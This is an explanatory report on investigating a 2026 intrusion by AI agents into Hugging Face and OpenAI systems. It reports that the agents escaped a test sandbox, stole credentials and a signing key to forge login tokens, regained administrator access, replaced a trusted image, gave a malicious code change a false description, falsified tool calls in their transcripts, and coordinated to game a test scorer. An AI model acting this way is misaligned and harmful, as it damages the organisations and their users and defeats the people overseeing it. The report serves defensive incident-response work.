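7. Tell users what happened, what they should do and what is still unknown.

Rebuilding before the logs are saved destroys evidence, and the intruder can get back into the rebuilt system if the old credentials still work. Warning users is the last step, but they need a first warning as soon as there is something they can do, even if the investigation will take weeks longer. If the intruder is still active, cutting off their network access comes before all of these steps.

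### Logs and credentials

Hugging Face had its own logs of what had reached its servers, and during the response it also recovered the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used as a base. Because the agents controlled that machine, its logs alone would be weak evidence, but an action that appears in both sets of logs is much better established.

The agents had encoded much of what they sent. noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only 25% of the exposed secrets recovered by decoding the traffic. Revoking only those would have left the other three-quarters working. It is safer to revoke every secret the affected machines could read, whether or not the logs show a theft. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company replaced the credentials it knew were exposed and began a broader precautionary replacement.

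Some keys can issue new credentials, so cancelling stolen credentials does not shut out an intruder who has such a key. At Hugging Face, the agents took a signing key and used it to make valid login tokens for themselves. OpenAI had the same problem on its own network. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a package store, and used it to become administrators again. The next day OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, but this would have achieved little while anyone still had a working key.

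Evidence is also weaker if it is copied after intruders could have altered it. The agents had coordinated through an improvised message board in OpenAI's package store, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had held administrator access to the system that stored it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, think it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any important way, but cannot rule it out.

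### What the agents could change, and what they changed

Reading a file does not alter it, so investigators have to settle access and modification separately. These are Hugging Face's main findings:

| Item | Access the agents had | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five customer datasets | Read | The agents read them | Recovered actions and platform logs |
| Internal database | Read | No writes, no bulk copying | Examination of servers, network logs |
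| Source code | Read and write | No unauthorised commits (recorded changes), branches or workflow changes | Review of the repositories |
| Software images and packages | Possible changes through the source code | No altered version shipped | Hashes matched the expected values |
| Public models, datasets and hosted apps | Write access to some users' accounts | No evidence of tampering | The disclosure gives no method |

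The matching hashes are the best evidence in the table, provided Hugging Face kept the expected values where the agents could not change them. Copies that users downloaded before July are a useful outside record.

According to OpenAI, the agents modified a private repository, opened a draft proposal to change its code, and set off an automated build that ran a small program of theirs. The proposal never became part of the main code, and its branch no longer exists. Hugging Face's finding about source code is compatible with this if it refers to code that remained or shipped, as Dubach words it in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. But a review of existing branches can miss a deleted one, and the build still ran, so everything it could write to belongs on the list in step 3. Reading the descriptions of changes would not have been enough either, because Wijk and colleagues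 found that the agent had given this one a harmless-sounding, inaccurate description.

The database finding has similar limits. noze writes that network logs rule out bulk extraction. Dubach writes, more carefully, that Hugging Face found no bulk extraction in the logs it reviewed and no database writes from the machines it examined. Dubach's version is better because these logs record how much data moved between machines and would not reveal a small theft. The agents opened one store of 136 keys, which would total about 4 kilobytes if each key was 256 bits long.

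Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with its public models and datasets, and that its images and packages were "verified clean". The first statement would be true even if nobody had looked for tampering, so it is weaker evidence than the second, which reports a check that would probably have exposed an alteration.

Even a thorough search by Hugging Face could miss some changes to public files, because a change made with a user's own credential looks like that user's work. Only the user knows whether they made it. The agents had found 14 exposed user credentials and confirmed that the accounts could write to the hub. Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. The agents also stored stolen data in public datasets on the hub, so Hugging Face's finding cannot apply to every public dataset there.

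### What a clean check is worth

The value of a clean result depends on how likely the check was to find an alteration. Suppose 5% of the systems on the list are altered, and a check catches 80% of alterations and never flags a clean system. Of 1,000 systems, 50 are altered. The check finds 40 of them and misses 10. The 950 clean systems pass as well, so 10 of the 960 that pass are altered:

P(altered, given a clean result) = (0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95) ≈ 1%

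The clean result lowered the probability of alteration from 5% to about 1%. A check that could not detect the alteration would have left it at 5%, no matter how many systems passed.

A second check that also catches 80%, with misses unrelated to those of the first, would find 8 of the remaining 10. That leaves 2 altered systems among 952, or 0.2%. But if both checks fail for the same reason, the second misses the same 10 systems and the probability stays at 1%. For example, two scanners that read a file through a compromised operating system can both receive a clean copy while the altered one runs. Reading the disk from another machine would then be a better additional check than running a third scanner.

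The starting probability matters as much as the check. For a server that merely shared a network with a compromised one, 5% might be reasonable. For a server on which the intruder ran code, 50% may be more realistic, and the same clean result lowers it only to about 17%. The overall risk also grows with the number of servers. If 41 servers passed the check but each still had an independent 1% chance of having been altered, the chance that at least one was altered would be about one in three, and at 17% each it would be nearly 100%.

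An organisation can estimate what share of alterations its check catches by planting harmless ones in copies of its systems. If the check finds 16 of 20, the estimate is 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. In the example, the probability that a system has been altered despite a clean result would be between 0.3% and 2.3%. The planted alterations also have to resemble those a real intruder would make, which is hard to arrange.

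### Why Hugging Face rebuilt a third of its infrastructure

Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. The agents had scattered code from their test across its servers. The test was about attacking software, so the code looked much like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. When responders could not tell whether a system contained harmless test code or a real rootkit, they rebuilt it.

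Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the industry's post-mortem, writes for SANS, a security training organisation, that the agents also left behind partly invented evidence. The responders had to work through more than 17,000 events mixed with the agents' monologues. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), which published the post-mortem, therefore recommends rebuilding from known-good images rather than reconstructing steps that may never have happened.

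This is sensible even if most of the rebuilding turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose the check in the earlier example also flags 10% of clean systems because of leftover test code. It then flags 95 clean systems along with the 40 altered ones. Rebuilding all 135 wastes about 70% of the work, but clearing them one at a time takes skilled people, and a single mistake leaves the intruder a way back. The third that Hugging Face rebuilt includes every system the responders could not clear, so it is a poor guide to how much the agents altered.

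An organisation can rebuild its systems quickly only if it has prepared to. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists immutable infrastructure among the measures that worked. Under this approach, staff never modify a running server, but replace it with a new one made from a stored image. Data that exists in only one place, such as users' records, can't be replaced this way, so staff have to check it and carry it over.

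The stored image also has to be clean. In OpenAI's package store, the agents replaced the content of a trusted image with their own under the same name. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that anyone else had loaded the false image. A team that rebuilt its servers from that store could have installed the false image while believing it had removed the agents.

A rebuild also does not fix a flaw that nobody has found. On 5 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took a compromised copy of its package store offline, saved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed testing on 7 July, and a day later agents were reaching the internet again. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face intrusion to a separate flaw in the same software.

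### Whether to trust the investigators' tools

Nobody could read 17,600 encoded actions by hand in the time available, so Hugging Face had AI models do much of the work. It first tried commercial models run by other companies, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack code. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left the company.

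Running the model locally protected confidentiality, but it did not guarantee that the model's analysis of the logs was correct. The model file needs the same checks as any other download, and the model should run on machines outside the compromised network. The attacker wrote part of the logs, so the logs could also contain prompt injection.

Ordinary software can confirm some of what such a model reports. The agents' messages carried checksums, short values computed from the content, so a program can test whether the model decoded a message correctly. There is no similar test for a judgement that some activity was only a decoy, so an investigator should check the original log entries before using that judgement to clear a system.

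Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had even more to read. They spent six days at OpenAI with more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long. They confirm in their report that they delegated much of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack.

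The investigators reported that their analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators did not catch the analysis agents lying but were "not confident we would have detected it if it occurred".

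The draft code change with the false description shows how a second reading can fail. The first analysis agent did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other attacking agents had approved the change. Using a different developer's model for the second reading would at least make a shared bias less likely.

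The transcripts were not fully reliable either. The attacking agents believed that a grader would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls. The cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot. They acknowledge that completely successful tampering might leave no trace, but they would then expect to have also seen some cases that were harder to spot but still detectable. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on the analysis agents having noticed such cases.

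They could test some results directly, by checking their reconstructed times against 20 exact ones from OpenAI and trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages back to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. From this they concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity. Their findings about who wrote to whom are therefore better supported than those about the agents' reasons.

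### Telling users, and correcting the account

Hugging Face published its first notice on 16 July, three days after cutting the agents off. It said it did not yet know whose agents they were or whether they had affected customers' data. The notice helped to identify the intruder. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, got in touch the next day to ask about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its own agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

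The account then changed several times. On 27 July Hugging Face published its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The timeline reported that the agents had read five customer datasets, while the industry post-mortem released that day reported three partial ones. Early wording described the datasets as containing solutions to the tests. Hugging Face later changed this to say that their names and files suggested a connection to the tests. It also corrected the duration, distinguishing the whole campaign, which lasted about four and a half days, from the two and a half days inside its systems.

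At the end of July, Hugging Face clarified that the cloud company Modal had not been hacked. The agents had used an unsecured service that a Modal customer was running on its platform. Fortune (2026) called the clarification a quiet update. Dubach argues that corrections are a normal part of an investigation as long as they are dated and users can see what changed. Users need those details to know whether advice they have already followed still applies.

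Hugging Face had believed that the agents were trying to steal test solutions, but by late August Wijk and colleagues had concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Either aim gives an intruder little reason to alter a public model. That makes tampering less likely, but it doesn't replace checking the files. Wijk and colleagues worked from OpenAI's records, so the finding that public models were unaltered still depends on Hugging Face's own investigation and the outside specialists it hired.

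### Which past outputs to withdraw, re-run or keep

The organisation first has to decide which period to examine. The period starts when the intruder could first have changed something and ends when staff have cleared or rebuilt the system, since an alteration keeps working after the intruder has gone. The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers from 11 July, but they had already used exposed user tokens to create a repository on the hub on 26 May. OpenAI has no evidence linking the two events, but anyone comparing a model with an old copy should still prefer a copy from before 26 May.

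The chance that a particular output is wrong because of the intrusion is

P(output altered) = P(system altered) × share of outputs that an altered system changes.

Suppose the recruiter's scoring system has passed a check that leaves a 1% chance it was altered, and an altered system would change one score in ten. Each score then has a 0.1% chance of having been changed. If a wrongful rejection does $5,000 worth of harm, the expected harm is $5 per rejection, far more than the few cents it costs to score a CV again. If the same system also suggests wording for emails, and a bad suggestion does $1 worth of harm, the expected harm is a tenth of a cent per suggestion, so the recruiter can keep the old ones. If someone had a reason to target a particular applicant, the chance that an altered system would change that applicant's score should be close to 1 rather than one in ten, which raises the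 expected harm to $50.

| Decision | When it applies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw at once, then re-run | Serious harm could happen before the new result arrives | Code that handles payments, medical advice a patient is following |
| Re-run, and leave in place meanwhile | A mistake would be serious but people can still reverse it | Rejections for a job that is still open |
| Keep | A mistake would do little harm, or independent evidence confirms the output | Suggested wording, a model file that matches an older copy |

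The new run must use a clean system and the original inputs from the organisation's own records. If the service logged its sampling seeds, replay can show whether the old output came from the right model. The recruiter should re-run every rejection, not just a sample, because an intruder may have targeted only one.

Rerunning a task does not always fix its output. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents joined the message board, where they exchanged ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce answers the test accepted. OpenAI uses such scores to decide what safeguards a model needs, so a false score could do serious harm. It should withdraw the scores from the affected runs. The agents also copied a private archive from a related test, CyberGym, and put it in a public dataset in encrypted pieces. Red Sky Alliance reports that they often left their encryption keys behind. If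 outsiders could have read those files, CyberGym needs new questions before anyone relies on its scores again.
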